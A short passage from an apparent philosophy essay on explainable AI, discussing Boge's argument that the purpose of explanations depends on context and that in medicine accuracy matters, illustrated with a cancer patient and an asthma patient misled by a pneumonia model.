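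Boge complains that pluralists say which explanation each person wants, but not what the person ultimately wants it for. He thinks that purpose depends more on the setting than on the individual. In medical practice, the ultimate aim is to use the most reliable methods, or simply to save lives. Explanations may help by making patients more willing to accept a method that works.

This gives pluralists a standard for judging explanations, but it also makes accuracy more important. An explanation may save a cancer patient's life by persuading her to choose the safer surgeon, but a similar one, which may be just as convincing, could kill an asthma patient by persuading her to accept the pneumonia model's advice. Anyone explaining a model to patients therefore needs to find out first whether following its advice would help them.
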